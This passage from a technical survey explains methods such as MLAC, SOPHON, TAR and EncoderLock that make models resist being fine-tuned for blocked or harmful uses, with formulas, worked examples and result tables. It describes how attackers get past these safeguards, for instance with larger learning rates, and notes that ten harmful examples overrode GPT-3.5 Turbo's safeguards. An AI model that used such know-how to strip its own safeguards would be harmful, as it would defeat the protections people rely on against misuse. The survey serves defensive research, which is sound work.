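The method then updates the listed weights to lower

L = L_S + log(1 + α·L_S/L_T)

where L_S is the loss on permitted images, L_T is the loss on blocked images and α is 1,000. Suppose L_S is 0.1. If L_T rises from 2 to 8, the logarithmic term falls from 3.93 to 2.60. Raising L_T from 8 to 32 lowers it by a further 1.19, to 1.42. The term can't go below zero, so unlike a loss that simply subtracts L_T, it does not need a cap. Its dependence on the ratio also keeps it from overwhelming L_S when L_S is small, which Ding and colleagues identify as a cause of instability in earlier methods.

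### Training against successive heads

Computing L_T requires a head that classifies the blocked images. If the owner kept the same head throughout, the encoder might learn to produce features that confuse that head but are still useful to another one. EncoderLock therefore repeats the following steps:

1. Select more weights and update the encoder against the current head.
2. Replace the head with a new one that has random weights.
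3. Train the new head on blocked images, using the features from the updated encoder.
4. Measure the new head's accuracy. Stop if it is below the target, or if the encoder has used up its allowance of changed weights. Otherwise, return to step 1.

Each new head acts as another attacker, so the encoder has to remove information that any head could use. Ding and colleagues tested this with MNIST as the permitted domain and USPS as the blocked one. They trained 16 different heads with one to four layers, all of which scored at least 99% on MNIST and no more than 17.9% on USPS.

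Other methods did poorly against the same attack. With MNIST-M permitted and USPS blocked, a new head's accuracy on USPS was 94.7% with an unprotected encoder, 90.6% with one protected by CUTI-domain, 77.3% with NTL, and 17.8% with EncoderLock. NTL had moved the two domains apart, but digits of the same class still formed clusters that a new head could separate.

### Unlabelled images and a written theme

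Without labels, the owner cannot train a head on the blocked task. SOPHON can work without labels by training predictions on blocked images towards an even split across classes. EncoderLock instead scrambles the features, using a contrastive loss. It makes an altered copy of each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours. The loss is low when an image's features are closer to those of its own copy than to those of other images' copies. Suppose an image in a batch of four has a similarity of 0.9 to its own copy and 0.1 to each of the other three copies. Its loss is −log(0.9/1.2) = 0.29. If all four similarities are equal, the loss rises to 1.39, and the features no longer identify the image.

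EncoderLock lowers this loss on permitted images and raises it on blocked ones, using the same logarithmic ratio. It does not need successive heads, because the loss acts directly on the features that every head receives.

The third version, which Ding and colleagues call zero-shot, needs only a theme. The language model GPT-4 writes ten descriptions of images that fit the theme, and the image generator Stable Diffusion makes 1,000 images from them. A separate vision model then measures how similar the images from different descriptions are. For example, "Antique Cannon" and "Futuristic Tank" gave similar images because both showed a gun barrel, so GPT-4 changed the descriptions to "Artillery System" and "Combat Vehicles". GPT-4 keeps rewriting the descriptions until the images are varied enough or stop becoming more varied. The owner then uses the images as unlabelled examples of the domain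 to block.

Ding and colleagues compared the versions on a ResNet-18 encoder. The permitted domain was ImageNette, which contains photographs from ten easily distinguished classes, and the blocked domain consisted of real photographs of military vehicles. The figures are accuracies after training a new head.

| Version | Blocked data the owner has | Permitted | Military vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
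| No protection | – | 96.6% | 60.6% |
| Labelled | Images and labels | 94.2% | 11.5% |
| Unlabelled | Images | 93.4% | 18.3% |
| Zero-shot | A theme | 92.9% | 23.7% |

Each reduction in the defender's information raised the attacker's accuracy and lowered the permitted user's. Still, knowing only a theme was enough to remove more than half of the attacker's accuracy. The results depend heavily on the synthetic images. The attacker's accuracy on military vehicles was 38.6% with GPT-4's unrevised descriptions and 41.8% with descriptions written by military enthusiasts. Cutting the image generator from 50 steps to 5 raised accuracy from 23.7% to 46.3%.

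On a larger encoder, a vision transformer from Facebook, accuracy on military vehicles was 21.6% with labels, 18.2% without them and 29.3% with only the theme. The lack of labels did not weaken the blocking here, but in tests on digits it sometimes weakened it greatly. When house numbers were permitted and synthetic digits were blocked, EncoderLock reduced a VGG-11 network's accuracy on the synthetic digits from 97.0% to 15.7% with labels, but only to 94.0% without them.

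Ding and colleagues also compared the labelled version with training from scratch on three pairs of digit sets, and report that the attacker did better by training a new model. This meets the usual standard for a defence against probing, but they did not test an attacker who updates the encoder's weights. Leaving this out is reasonable for an encoder behind a paid service, but anyone can download the Facebook encoder and fine-tune all of it.

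### Blocking too much or too little

A defence can miss the real misuse or damage uses that the owner never meant to block. EncoderLock's tests on digits show both errors. In the table, house numbers are the permitted domain, USPS is the blocked domain, and the other sets are domains the owner does not want to block. Every figure is the accuracy of a new head.

| Digits | No protection | NTL | EncoderLock, labelled | EncoderLock, unlabelled |
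|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (permitted) | 94.0% | 78.0% | 87.3% | 94.7% |
| USPS (blocked) | 92.7% | 88.4% | 19.7% | 17.1% |
| MNIST | 95.3% | 96.3% | 12.0% | 94.2% |
| MNIST-M | 71.5% | 72.3% | 51.9% | 70.3% |
| Synthetic digits | 97.0% | 92.6% | 84.8% | 96.9% |

NTL failed to block USPS. The labelled version of EncoderLock blocked it but also made the encoder almost useless for MNIST, which looks similar. The unlabelled version blocked USPS without this damage to MNIST, but it worked less well when the researchers blocked MNIST-M instead. It left accuracy on MNIST-M at 50.8%, while the labelled version lowered it to 14.6% and again damaged MNIST, where accuracy fell to 17.3%.

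The same spillover appeared with military vehicles. All versions of EncoderLock reduced performance more on a set of weapon images from a video game than on sets of ordinary vehicles and animals. Heat maps of the parts of an image that influenced the encoder suggest that this happened because the protected encoders relied less on the tank's gun barrel than the unprotected one did. The effect on weapons was unintended, though an owner who fears military use might welcome it.

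Source-only methods block everything outside the permitted domain by design, so they are more likely to damage uses the owner would have allowed. Non-transferable behaviour can spread even when the defender knows the blocked domain. *Your Transferability Barrier is Fragile* reports that NTL models do worse on domains not used in their training, and Hong and colleagues note that even slightly altered permitted images are affected. Wang and colleagues point out that DSO handles only a single permitted domain. An owner who wants an MNIST classifier to fail on USPS but work on house numbers cannot use it.

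The argument for blocking only the nearest domains is that a model does poorly on distant ones anyway. For example, one model scored 91% on one collection of photographs and 51% on another, so only the first seemed worth blocking. The argument is sound for a model that people use as released, but weaker once an attacker can train it. A new head trained on the unprotected ImageNette encoder reached 60.6% on military vehicles, which look nothing like most of the classes in ImageNette.

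Language models raise the same difficulty, because no collection of harmful requests and answers covers every kind of harm. SEAM, a 2025 method for language models, was therefore tested on categories of harm missing from its training data. Ding and colleagues suggest using language models to recognise harmful content, so that owners need not specify each blocked domain. The 2026 pre-training method with a secret mask avoids having to choose which domains to block by making fine-tuning harder for every task.

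## The first self-destructing model, 2022

Most of the training methods described so far measure how badly a model does on blocked data at release. EncoderLock also trains against new classifier heads, but on the assumption that nobody can change the encoder. In 2022, Henderson and four colleagues at Stanford University had already trained against fine-tuning of the whole model. They repeatedly simulated an attacker fine-tuning it for the blocked task, then changed the starting weights so that the same attack would work less well. They called the result a self-destructing model.

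### Task blocking

Henderson and colleagues called the problem they wanted to solve task blocking. The developer wants a model that performs like any other pre-trained model on permitted tasks but is so hard to adapt to a harmful task that an attacker would rather start from scratch.

Other proposals at the time mostly tried to control access. Some targeted the supply of talent, data and computing power, and others kept models behind licences or restricted online interfaces. One group suggested a review board to decide how developers release their models. Limiting access makes models harder for outsiders to audit and study. Henderson and colleagues wanted developers to be able to publish their weights and still hinder misuse.

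They argued that task blocking could complement access limits and make them more effective. Limiting someone's access to data does little if a hundred examples are enough to turn a public model into a surveillance tool, but it does much more if they need as many examples as they would with an untrained network.

The 2022 paper formally describes an attacker who picks the best method from a set of adaptation methods, where the size of the set represents the attacker's budget. It defines two measures of the attacker's advantage, one in data and one in computing power, but its experiments use only the data measure.

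The developer also has to know the harmful use in advance and have data that approximates it. Henderson and colleagues compare this to red teaming, the security practice of attacking your own system to find its weaknesses before real attackers do. They let the developer decide which uses count as harmful.

### Meta-learning

Their method comes from meta-learning, which trains a model so that its later training will go a certain way. Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, used it to make models easy to fine-tune. Finn later became one of the five Stanford researchers. The goal in 2017 was a model that could, for example, recognise a Segway after seeing one or a few pictures of it. Their algorithm, MAML, repeats four steps:

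1. Choose a practice task and copy the model's current weights.
2. Fine-tune the copy on a few examples of the task.
3. Measure the copy's loss on other examples of the same task.
4. Adjust the original weights so that a copy fine-tuned in this way would have a lower loss.

The fine-tuning in step 2 is the inner loop, and the repeated adjustment in step 4 is the outer loop. One inner step gives the copy the weights θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ), where θ is the original weights, α is the inner learning rate and ∇L is the gradient of the loss. The outer loop then changes θ to lower L(θ′). Doing this exactly also requires calculating how a change in θ would alter the inner gradient, which takes an extra pass through the network.

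Task blocking reverses the outer loop so that it raises the loss after fine-tuning. A model with two weights, a and b, shows why the simulation matters. Its output is a × b, the right answer is 1, and the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The table compares two sets of starting weights under plain gradient descent.

| Starting weights | Loss at release | Loss after 5 steps, learning rate 0.1 | Steps to get below 0.16, learning rate 0.1 | Steps to get below 0.16, learning rate 0.5 |
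|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0, b = 1 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 5 | 1 |
| a = 0.01, b = 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 47 | 11 |

The two models look equally bad at release, but a defender who simulates a few steps of fine-tuning will choose the second. Its gradients are tiny, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. An attacker can still fine-tune the model out of this state, and a higher learning rate cuts the number of steps needed from 47 to 11.

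### Meta-Learned Adversarial Censoring

Henderson and colleagues named their algorithm Meta-Learned Adversarial Censoring (MLAC). The model consists of a feature extractor and a head for the permitted task, and the simulated attacker has a separate head for the harmful task. Each round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a fine-tuning recipe for the simulated attacker, such as K steps with the Adam optimizer.
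2. Copy the feature extractor and the attacker's head, and fine-tune both on harmful-task examples.
3. After each of the K steps, measure the copy's loss on a separate batch of harmful-task examples.
4. Measure the original model's loss on permitted examples.
5. Update the original feature extractor to lower the permitted loss minus the average harmful loss.
6. Update the attacker's starting head and learning rate to lower the average harmful loss, which strengthens the next attack.
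7. Update the head for the permitted task.

In symbols, step 5 lowers

L = ℓ_d − (1/K) · (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_K)

where ℓ_d is the loss on the permitted task and ℓ_k is the attacker's loss after k steps. Without ℓ_d, training could raise the attacker's loss by wrecking the whole network.

The harmful task in the experiment has two possible answers, so the extractor could raise the attacker's loss just by swapping them, a weakness that DSO shares. MLAC therefore finds the best linear adjustment of the attacker's two scores, using weights between −1 and 1, before measuring the loss. If the copy gives the right answer a probability of only 10%, its loss is 2.30. Swapping the scores raises the probability to 90% and cuts the loss to 0.11, so the defender gains almost nothing by swapping the answers.

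The adjustment also caps the loss. With all its weights set to zero, it gives the two answers equal probability and a loss of 0.69, so the best adjustment never does worse than that. Training against the attacker therefore has an end point, unlike training with a plain reversed loss.

Without the simulated steps and the adjustment, MLAC is the same as adversarial censoring, a 2015 method. Adversarial censoring adds a layer that predicts an unwanted attribute from the features, then trains the features to make those predictions fail.

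### Hiding gender in biographies

The experiment used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled with each person's profession and gender. The permitted task was to identify the profession, and the blocked task was to identify the gender. Henderson and colleagues chose this example mainly as a demonstration, but they point out that a state could automatically identify people's religion, sexual orientation or other traits to persecute minorities.

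In the original texts, an untrained network learned to identify gender with over 90% accuracy from only ten examples, presumably because pronouns revealed it. Pre-training therefore offered almost no advantage to block, so the researchers replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their". To save computing power, they used BERT-tiny, a miniature version of BERT, and ran MLAC on it for 50,000 rounds.

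They then attacked the finished model with 20, 50, 100 or 200 labelled biographies. For each attack, an automated search tried 50 combinations of learning rate, batch size, number of steps (up to 1,000) and layers to freeze, using the results of earlier trials to choose later ones. The search could check its progress on the full evaluation set, an advantage a real attacker with 200 examples would not have. They repeated the whole search six times with different random seeds and samples of biographies.

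The results come as graphs, on which accuracy at identifying gender runs from 55% to 80%:

- With 16 simulated steps, the MLAC model did about as well as a randomly initialised network at every sample size. This is the standard that Henderson and colleagues had set for a successful defence.
- Adversarial censoring appeared to have no effect once the attacker had fine-tuned the model.
- The number of simulated steps mattered a great deal. The researchers compared 0, 4 and 16, and 16 were enough even though the real attacker could take up to 1,000.
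- Adjusting the attacker's scores helped modestly.

On the permitted task, identifying professions, the MLAC model did better than an ordinary BERT-tiny model that had seen only a few examples. The researchers acknowledge that this comparison favors MLAC, which had trained on the profession task throughout. The result still shows that blocking one task left the other intact, even though both use the same biographies.

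### What the experiment left open

Henderson and colleagues called the work a first step and listed what remained to be done. They had not tried the method on larger models or checked whether the block held on related datasets that MLAC had not trained on. Their attacker used ordinary fine-tuning, but stronger attackers might use adapters or prefix tuning, which trains a short set of extra inputs without changing the original weights. They also had not tested whether users could still fine-tune the model for harmless purposes, a large gap because such users are the main reason to publish a general model.

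The name "self-destructing model" also overstates what the method does. MLAC keeps the attacker from learning the blocked task, but it isn't designed to damage the model's other abilities, and the experiment didn't measure those abilities after an attack. The result is therefore an early case of non-fine-tunable learning rather than a self-degrading model.

Henderson was similarly cautious a year later in *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023), an article for Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. The article describes the area as "extremely nascent" and the experiment as a success in a constrained setting. It also reports that fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, at a cost of $0.20, overrode many of the safeguards in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much larger model.

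### MLAC on a large language model

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) adapted MLAC to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model with eight billion weights. They wanted to stop attackers from restoring knowledge that could help someone build weapons. A language model chooses among many thousands of next tokens, so the adjustment for two answers does not apply, and they reversed the attacker's loss instead. Training diverged under many settings until they capped the loss at the value it has when the model gives every token in its vocabulary equal probability.

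The test used multiple-choice questions, on which guessing gives 25%. The scores after attacks are averages over 24 to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of them 500 steps long.

| Blocked subject | Undefended | MLAC at release | MLAC after attacks | General knowledge, undefended | General knowledge, MLAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5% | 31.2% | 50.6% | 67.3% | 49.1% |
| Chemical security | 47.8% | 29.9% | 33.6% | 68.2% | 47.8% |
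| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 26.6% | 35.1% | 68.2% | 36.0% |

The adapted MLAC prevented attackers from recovering part of the blocked knowledge, but it lowered the model's general-knowledge score by 18 to 32 points. These figures come from researchers proposing a rival method, TAR, which also trains against simulated attackers. In 2022, the permitted task had been a single classification problem, which was easy to preserve. TAR held attackers' scores on the blocked knowledge to between 27.1% and 35.2% and left the model's general-knowledge score between 54.7% and 60.7%.

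Tamirisa and colleagues traced part of the difference to the reversed loss. Training with it made the attacker's loss explode during the first few simulated steps, while it stayed low at later steps. MLAC's average can reward this. For example, losses of 11, 11, 0.5 and 0.5 over four simulated steps average 5.75, which scores better than a loss of 5 at every step, but an attacker who keeps training ends with a loss of 0.5. For blocked knowledge, TAR instead rewards uncertainty in the attacked model's predictions, which eventually held the simulated attacker back at every step.

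### Why a large learning rate might get through

Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025) argue in *Self-Destructive Language Models* that MLAC does not link the harmful objective to the harmless one, so its models remain vulnerable to large learning rates or large amounts of harmful data. The formula for L lacks this link because it measures the permitted loss only at the released weights and the harmful loss only at the attacked weights. Nothing in it makes the permitted task get worse as the harmful one improves. An attacker who gets past the obstacle, as in the two-weight example, may therefore end up with a model that is both harmful and fully capable. Wang, Zhu and Wang's own method, SEAM, makes harmful and harmless learning work against each other.

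Wang and colleagues did not test MLAC because they regarded TAR as its improved version for language models. The attacker in the 2022 experiment had also searched over learning rates and still failed, though with no more than 200 examples and a tiny model. The criticism has some support from tests of TAR, whose resistance varied when attackers used learning rates unlike those in its simulated attacks or fine-tuned only a small part of the model.

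### What later work kept

Researchers continued to use simulated attackers after the 2022 algorithm. Deng and colleagues built SOPHON around simulated fine-tuning of image models, an idea they took from MAML, and later research on removing dangerous knowledge from language models uses it too. In *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (2025), Sondej, Yang and colleagues switched off the parts of such a method one at a time on three models with between 14 million and about a billion weights. Simulating an attacker tended to help, though not in every set-up, and it clearly helped when they removed knowledge of hazardous biology. Most of their improvement over TAR came from another rule, which skips any change to a weight that would work against the model's ordinary abilities.

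They also suggest why the simulation helps, though they did not test the explanation directly. Ordinary training against a harmful skill may only make the relevant parts of the network dormant, and gradients cannot erase dormant parts. Fine-tuning a copy on the harmful task would reactivate those parts, so the next update could reach them.

Henderson helped test the newer defences with Qi, Wei and colleagues, whose 2025 paper *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* warned against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state. Tests from May 2026 by Zloczower and colleagues justify the warning. In all 72 of their runs on defended language models, continued fine-tuning left the model more harmful than it was at release, though in a few cases only slightly.

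## SOPHON: blocking a domain even after fine-tuning, 2024

MLAC had resisted an attacker with at most 200 examples and a miniature language model. In April 2024 Deng and colleagues, from Zhejiang University and the Chinese company Ant Group, published SOPHON, which uses the same kind of simulated attack to protect image classifiers of up to 54 million weights and an image-generating model. They also coined the term "non-fine-tunable learning". SOPHON takes its name from an alien supercomputer that sabotages technology on Earth in Cixin Liu's novel *The Three-Body Problem*.

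SOPHON addresses the case where an owner wants to publish a trained model but fears one known misuse, such as guessing people's sexual orientation or producing sexually explicit pictures. The owner can collect samples of that misuse and change the model before release. The attacker downloads the model, has other samples from the same domain, may know that SOPHON protects the model, and can fine-tune it in any way.

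### The formal problem

As before, f₀ is the original model, f the protected one, L the average loss and φ the attacker's fine-tuning, which here comes from a set Φ of possible strategies. The owner would ideally choose the weights of f to make

E[L(φ(f))] on blocked data as large as possible,

while keeping

E[max(0, L(f) − L(f₀))] < λ on permitted data.

E is an average, taken over blocked images and strategies in the first line and over permitted images in the second. λ is the damage the owner will tolerate. Because of the max, only increases in loss count. If the loss rises from 0.1 to 0.2 on one permitted image and falls from 0.3 to 0.1 on another, the average loss falls, but the value in the second line is still 0.05, the average of 0.1 for the first image and 0 for the other.

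A hard limit like this is difficult to combine with gradient training, so Deng and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. The owner minimises

−E[L(φ(f))] on blocked data + μ · E[L(f)] on permitted data

where μ sets how much the permitted domain matters. The first term is still a problem, because φ may be thousands of training steps long and no formula gives its result. Nor did Deng and colleagues know of any quick measurement of a model that reliably predicts how well it will do after fine-tuning. They therefore borrowed the inner and outer loops of MAML, the meta-learning method, and estimated the term by running short attacks.

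### The algorithm

SOPHON starts from the original weights and alternates between two phases. Deng and colleagues call them fine-tuning suppression and normal training reinforcement. One round goes as follows:

1. Draw several simulated attackers. Each gets a learning rate from 0.000001, 0.00001, 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.01, and a batch size from 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250.
2. Give each attacker a copy of the current model, either complete or without its trained last layer.
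3. Let each attacker take one step with the Adam optimizer on a batch of blocked images, updating every weight. Then measure the copy's loss on a different batch of blocked images.
4. Repeat step 3 until each attacker has taken 50 steps.
5. Add up the losses from every step of every attacker, with a weight for each.
6. Change the original weights, in one Adam step, so that the attackers would have done worse.
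7. Take one ordinary training step on permitted images, to repair damage from step 6.

The published settings use 800 rounds, with a learning rate of 0.0003 for step 6 and 0.0005 for step 7. These two learning rates and the number of times each phase runs per round set the balance in place of the factor μ, which does not appear in the algorithm.

Summing over all 50 steps means the owner does not have to guess when the attacker will stop. Using only the last step could favour a model that learns the blocked task quickly and then forgets it. Fifty steps is still far shorter than a real attack, which lasted 5,000 steps in the paper's main experiment. Deng and colleagues chose 50 because it takes less compute than training an attacker until it stops improving.

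The defence still takes a lot of computation. Training ran on three GPUs, each simulating one attacker per round, for a total of 120,000 simulated training steps, each followed by a test. Hong and colleagues list heavy resource use among the weaknesses of this kind of defence.

MLAC trains its attacker's classification head and learning rate to make the next attack stronger, whereas SOPHON draws these settings at random. MLAC also combines the permitted and blocked losses into one update, while SOPHON takes separate steps for them. The two methods differ most in the loss that measures the attacker's failure.

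### The first-order shortcut

As in MAML, an exact version of step 6 would have to compute how changing the starting weights alters the attacker's 50 steps. SOPHON instead uses an approximation that Finn and colleagues tested alongside MAML. It takes the gradient at the attacker's weights and applies it directly to the original weights, as if the attacker's steps would be the same from any starting point. Finn and colleagues found that this worked nearly as well as the exact method for making models easy to fine-tune.

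It is less clear that the shortcut works as well for making models hard to fine-tune. The earlier model has two weights, a and b, its output is a × b, and the right answer is 1. If it starts at a = 0 and b = 1, only a can improve at first, and the size of b determines how fast. After one simulated step at a learning rate of 0.1, the defender uses these gradients to decide which weights to move.

| | Gradient for a | Gradient for b |
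|---|---|---|
| Exact calculation | −0.82 | −0.18 |
| First-order shortcut | −0.90 | −0.09 |

To slow the attacker, the defender should shrink b. The shortcut pushes b only half as hard because it ignores b's effect on the attacker's speed. It mostly raises the loss at the points the attacker passes through. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the shortcut may make the algorithm less accurate, and leave a better approximation to future work.

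### Why raising the ordinary loss diverges

In step 3, the defender could simply maximize the attacker's cross-entropy loss. As with other untargeted methods, this can diverge, because the gradient on the true class's score is p − 1, where p is the probability of the true class, and its size grows as the model gets worse.

Deng and colleagues replaced −ln(p) with −ln(1 − p), which they call inverse cross-entropy. The defender minimises this loss, which is large when the model is right and falls to zero when it is wrong. The loss's gradient with respect to the true class's score is p. The table gives the size of the gradients of both losses as the defence succeeds.

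| Probability of the true class | Cross-entropy | Inverse cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Cross-entropy gives the weakest gradient when the model still classifies the blocked image correctly and the strongest when the model is already badly wrong. The inverse loss does the opposite. Deng and colleagues show five training runs with cross-entropy that failed, some because the loss became an invalid number and others because it jumped abruptly. They used their own two classification losses more than 200 times without any instability. They don't report how often cross-entropy succeeded, so its failure rate is unknown.

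Researchers who remove knowledge from language models had already run into the same problem. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) studied gradient ascent, which raises a model's loss on the text it should forget. Even after the model stops giving the unwanted answer, each further step changes its output by about the same amount, so it keeps drifting from its starting point. In their tests, the model soon lost all general usefulness and wrote gibberish.

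The inverse loss also removes the incentive for large losses early in the attack, which Tamirisa and colleagues found that MLAC's reversed loss can create. In the earlier example, losses of 11, 11, 0.5 and 0.5 scored better for the defender than a steady 5. Under inverse cross-entropy, where lower is better for the defender, the first case averages 0.47 and the second 0.007. Making a wrong model even more wrong barely lowers the inverse loss, so the steps at which the attacker succeeds dominate the average.

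But plain gradient ascent does not always diverge. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) trained small language models from scratch on text from which they had removed medical documents. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that raised the loss on some of the removed documents. They compared this with six gentler losses in models with 113 million weights. One loss pushed the model towards giving every word equal probability, and another stopped pushing once the right word's probability fell below that level. Plain gradient ascent gave the best trade-off between general ability and the amount of fine-tuning needed to restore medical knowledge.

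Glarou and Jaggi suggest that the ordinary steps between suppression steps kept the rest of the model useful, so the suppression did not need a target of its own. SOPHON begins with a finished model and takes one repair step for each suppression step. The comparison also rests on a single fine-tuning run per setting, with no simulated attackers. It suggests that the danger of cross-entropy depends on how strongly and how often the defender applies suppression, and that a slower schedule might also have solved the problem that the bounded losses solve.

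### Blocking one task or every task

The second classification loss, which Deng and colleagues call KL divergence from uniform distribution, pushes the model's predictions towards an even split. For C classes it is

−(1/C) · Σ ln(C · pⱼ)

where pⱼ is the probability of class j and the sum runs over all the classes. The loss is zero when every class has probability 1/C. The gradient on each class's score is that class's probability minus 1/C. With ten classes, a class at 0.9 has a gradient of 0.8, a class at 0.1 has none, and a class at 0.01 has a gradient of −0.09, which raises its probability again. The inverse loss by contrast keeps pushing the true class towards zero, though ever more weakly.

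The uniform loss trains the model to assign equal probability to every class, so it needs no labels and applies whatever the classes represent. The inverse loss uses the true class, so it affects only the task that the labels define. Deng and colleagues give the example of an owner who wants to prevent racial profiling from photographs of faces. With race labels, the inverse loss blocks classification by race and can leave other tasks, such as identifying gender, intact. The uniform loss blocks all classification of those photographs.

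An owner who fears one use of a kind of data would therefore choose the inverse loss, and an owner who wants nobody to classify the data at all would choose the uniform loss. This argument comes from the formulas. Deng and colleagues did not protect a model against one task and then fine-tune it for another on the same pictures. The simulated attackers also have to learn something, presumably from labels, so even the uniform loss measures failure only after training on particular tasks. Two tasks on the same faces may also rely on the same features, in which case blocking one would damage the other with either loss.

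### Denial of service for image generators

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing it step by step. To train one, developers add varying amounts of random noise to real images, and the model learns to predict the noise from the noisy image. The usual loss is the mean squared error, the average of (ε̂ − ε)², where ε is the true noise and ε̂ is the prediction.

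Raising this loss causes the same problem as before, because its gradient, 2(ε̂ − ε), grows with the error. If the true noise at one pixel is 0.5, the gradient is −0.2 when the prediction is 0.4, and −7 once the defender has driven the prediction to −3. Deng and colleagues show three failed runs, including one in which the loss abruptly fell to zero several times.

SOPHON instead uses a denial-of-service loss, the average of ε̂², where ε̂ is the noise the model predicts. The loss trains the model to predict that noisy pictures from the blocked domain contain no noise, so the model removes nothing and the pictures stay noisy. The gradient is 2ε̂, which approaches zero as the prediction does. The method needs only unlabeled images from the blocked domain.

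Deng and colleagues tested SOPHON on a diffusion model trained on CIFAR-100. The blocked domain was CelebA, a set of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The table gives the mean squared error they reported on the faces, so higher numbers are better for the defender.

| Epochs of training on faces | From scratch | Unprotected model | SOPHON |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.477 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.614 | 0.457 | 0.913 |
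| 5 | 0.511 | 0.449 | 0.892 |
| 10 | 0.490 | 0.447 | 0.842 |
| 15 | 0.483 | 0.445 | 0.750 |
| 20 | 0.479 | 0.445 | 0.705 |

The protected model's error of 0.990 at release is close to 1, the error of a model that always predicts zero, because the noise has a variance of 1. On the permitted images, the error rose only from 0.478 to 0.500. The unprotected model had never trained on CelebA but still started at 0.477, as good as a new model after 20 epochs on faces. Noise removal evidently carries over well between kinds of images, so pretraining gave a large advantage for SOPHON to remove.

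After 20 epochs, the protected model was still worse than a model trained from scratch was after one epoch. In the sample pictures, it could hardly clean up a face, while the other two models did this well. On FFHQ, a smaller set of more varied faces, fine-tuning the protected model also gave worse results than training from scratch.

These figures and samples come from removing noise from real photographs, whereas the misuse Deng and colleagues had in mind was creating new faces. The trend is also a reason for caution, because the protected model was learning faster in the second half of the attack than in the first. Its error fell by 0.071 between epochs 1 and 10 and by 0.137 between epochs 10 and 20, when the diffusion experiment ended.

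### Results on image classifiers

The main classification experiment uses CAFormer, a classifier with 53.9 million weights, with ImageNette as the permitted domain and CIFAR-10 as the blocked one. The earlier figures for undefended and NTL models come from the same experiment. Deng and colleagues gave half of the CIFAR-10 training images to the defender and half to the attacker, and repeated each attack five times. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after 20 epochs of fine-tuning.

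| Model | ImageNette, at release | Last layer kept, all weights updated | Last layer reset, all weights updated | Last layer reset, only that layer updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 99.6% | 84.8% | 85.1% | 44.5% |
| NTL | 90.2% | 84.4% | 86.7% | 56.2% |
| SOPHON | 96.2% | 15.2% | 13.3% | 10.4% |

Training from scratch gives 62.7% accuracy. After each of the three attacks, the SOPHON model's accuracy was far lower, close to the 10% expected from guessing. NTL gave almost no protection and reduced accuracy on the permitted photographs more than SOPHON did.

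SOPHON lowers the model's accuracy on the ImageNette test set from 99.6% to 96.2%, which raises the number of errors on its 500 pictures from 2 to 19.

The method did about as well with other blocked domains. Deng and colleagues trained a separate protected model for each. One of these domains was CINIC-10, a larger set of small pictures in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.

| Blocked domain | From scratch | Unprotected model | SOPHON | SOPHON on ImageNette |
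|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.7% | 84.9% | 14.3% | 96.2% |
| CINIC-10 | 51.3% | 74.4% | 8.8% | 97.6% |
| STL10 | 46.3% | 71.7% | 11.0% | 97.4% |
| MNIST | 98.4% | 99.0% | 11.8% | 97.6% |
| SVHN | 84.8% | 93.2% | 19.6% | 97.8% |

On SVHN, accuracy was exactly 19.6% at every checkpoint in every run, and on MNIST it stayed at 11.3% for most of the attack. A model that ignores the picture and always answers 1, the most common digit in both test sets, would get these scores.

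On CIFAR-10, some settings produced a different failure. With a learning rate of 0.00001, the SOPHON model's accuracy was between 0.9% and 1.4% at every checkpoint from epoch 1 to epoch 20. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time, because the ten classes are equally common. To be wrong 99% of the time, the model must still detect something about the right class in order to avoid it. The inverse loss encourages this behaviour, which resembles the weakness of models that have merely swapped their answers. The simulated attackers retrain the last layer, which should expose a simple swap, but the low accuracy suggests that the protection had not erased all the network's information about the blocked images.

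Deng and colleagues also protected four older classifiers against fine-tuning on CIFAR-10. After 20 epochs, the attacker's accuracy was 16.7% with ResNet-50, 11.9% with ResNet-34, 12.0% with ResNet-18 and 18.0% with VGG, while the same architectures trained from scratch reached 61.5% to 78.8%. The attacker did not need the owner's ResNet-18 weights, since a network trained from scratch reached 72.1% and the fine-tuned unprotected one reached 71.5%.

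SOPHON reports that larger models kept higher accuracy on the permitted domain, from 91.2% for the smallest to 96.2% for the largest, and suggests that extra weights make it easier to keep that accuracy while blocking the restricted domain. But the unprotected models rank in nearly the same order. Protection lowered accuracy by 3.4 to 4.2 points across all five models, and by 3.6 points for both ResNet-50 and ResNet-18, which is half the size, so there is little sign here that larger models lose less accuracy.

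The experiments have three gaps. The attacker's images always came from the same dataset as the defender's, so they don't show whether a model protected against fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 would also resist fine-tuning on STL10, which has nearly the same classes. Deng and colleagues didn't fine-tune a protected model for a harmless new task, so they would not have noticed a general inability to learn. They also mention preliminary tests in which SOPHON withstood LoRA on the CAFormer model, but they give no figures.

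### Thirty more epochs

The attacks so far used Momentum, an optimizer that adds part of the previous step to each new one. Momentum and the closely related Nesterov take steps in proportion to the size of the gradient. Adagrad and Adadelta, like Adam, rescale their steps by the size of past gradients, so tiny gradients slow them much less. Deng and colleagues tried all five against the CAFormer model, with CIFAR-10 blocked. Accuracy rose late in the attacks with Adagrad, Adadelta and Adam, so they ran those for another 30 epochs, until the models stopped improving.

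| Optimizer | From scratch, 20 epochs | Unprotected model, 20 epochs | SOPHON, 20 epochs | SOPHON, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum | 62.2% | 85.0% | 10.6% | – |
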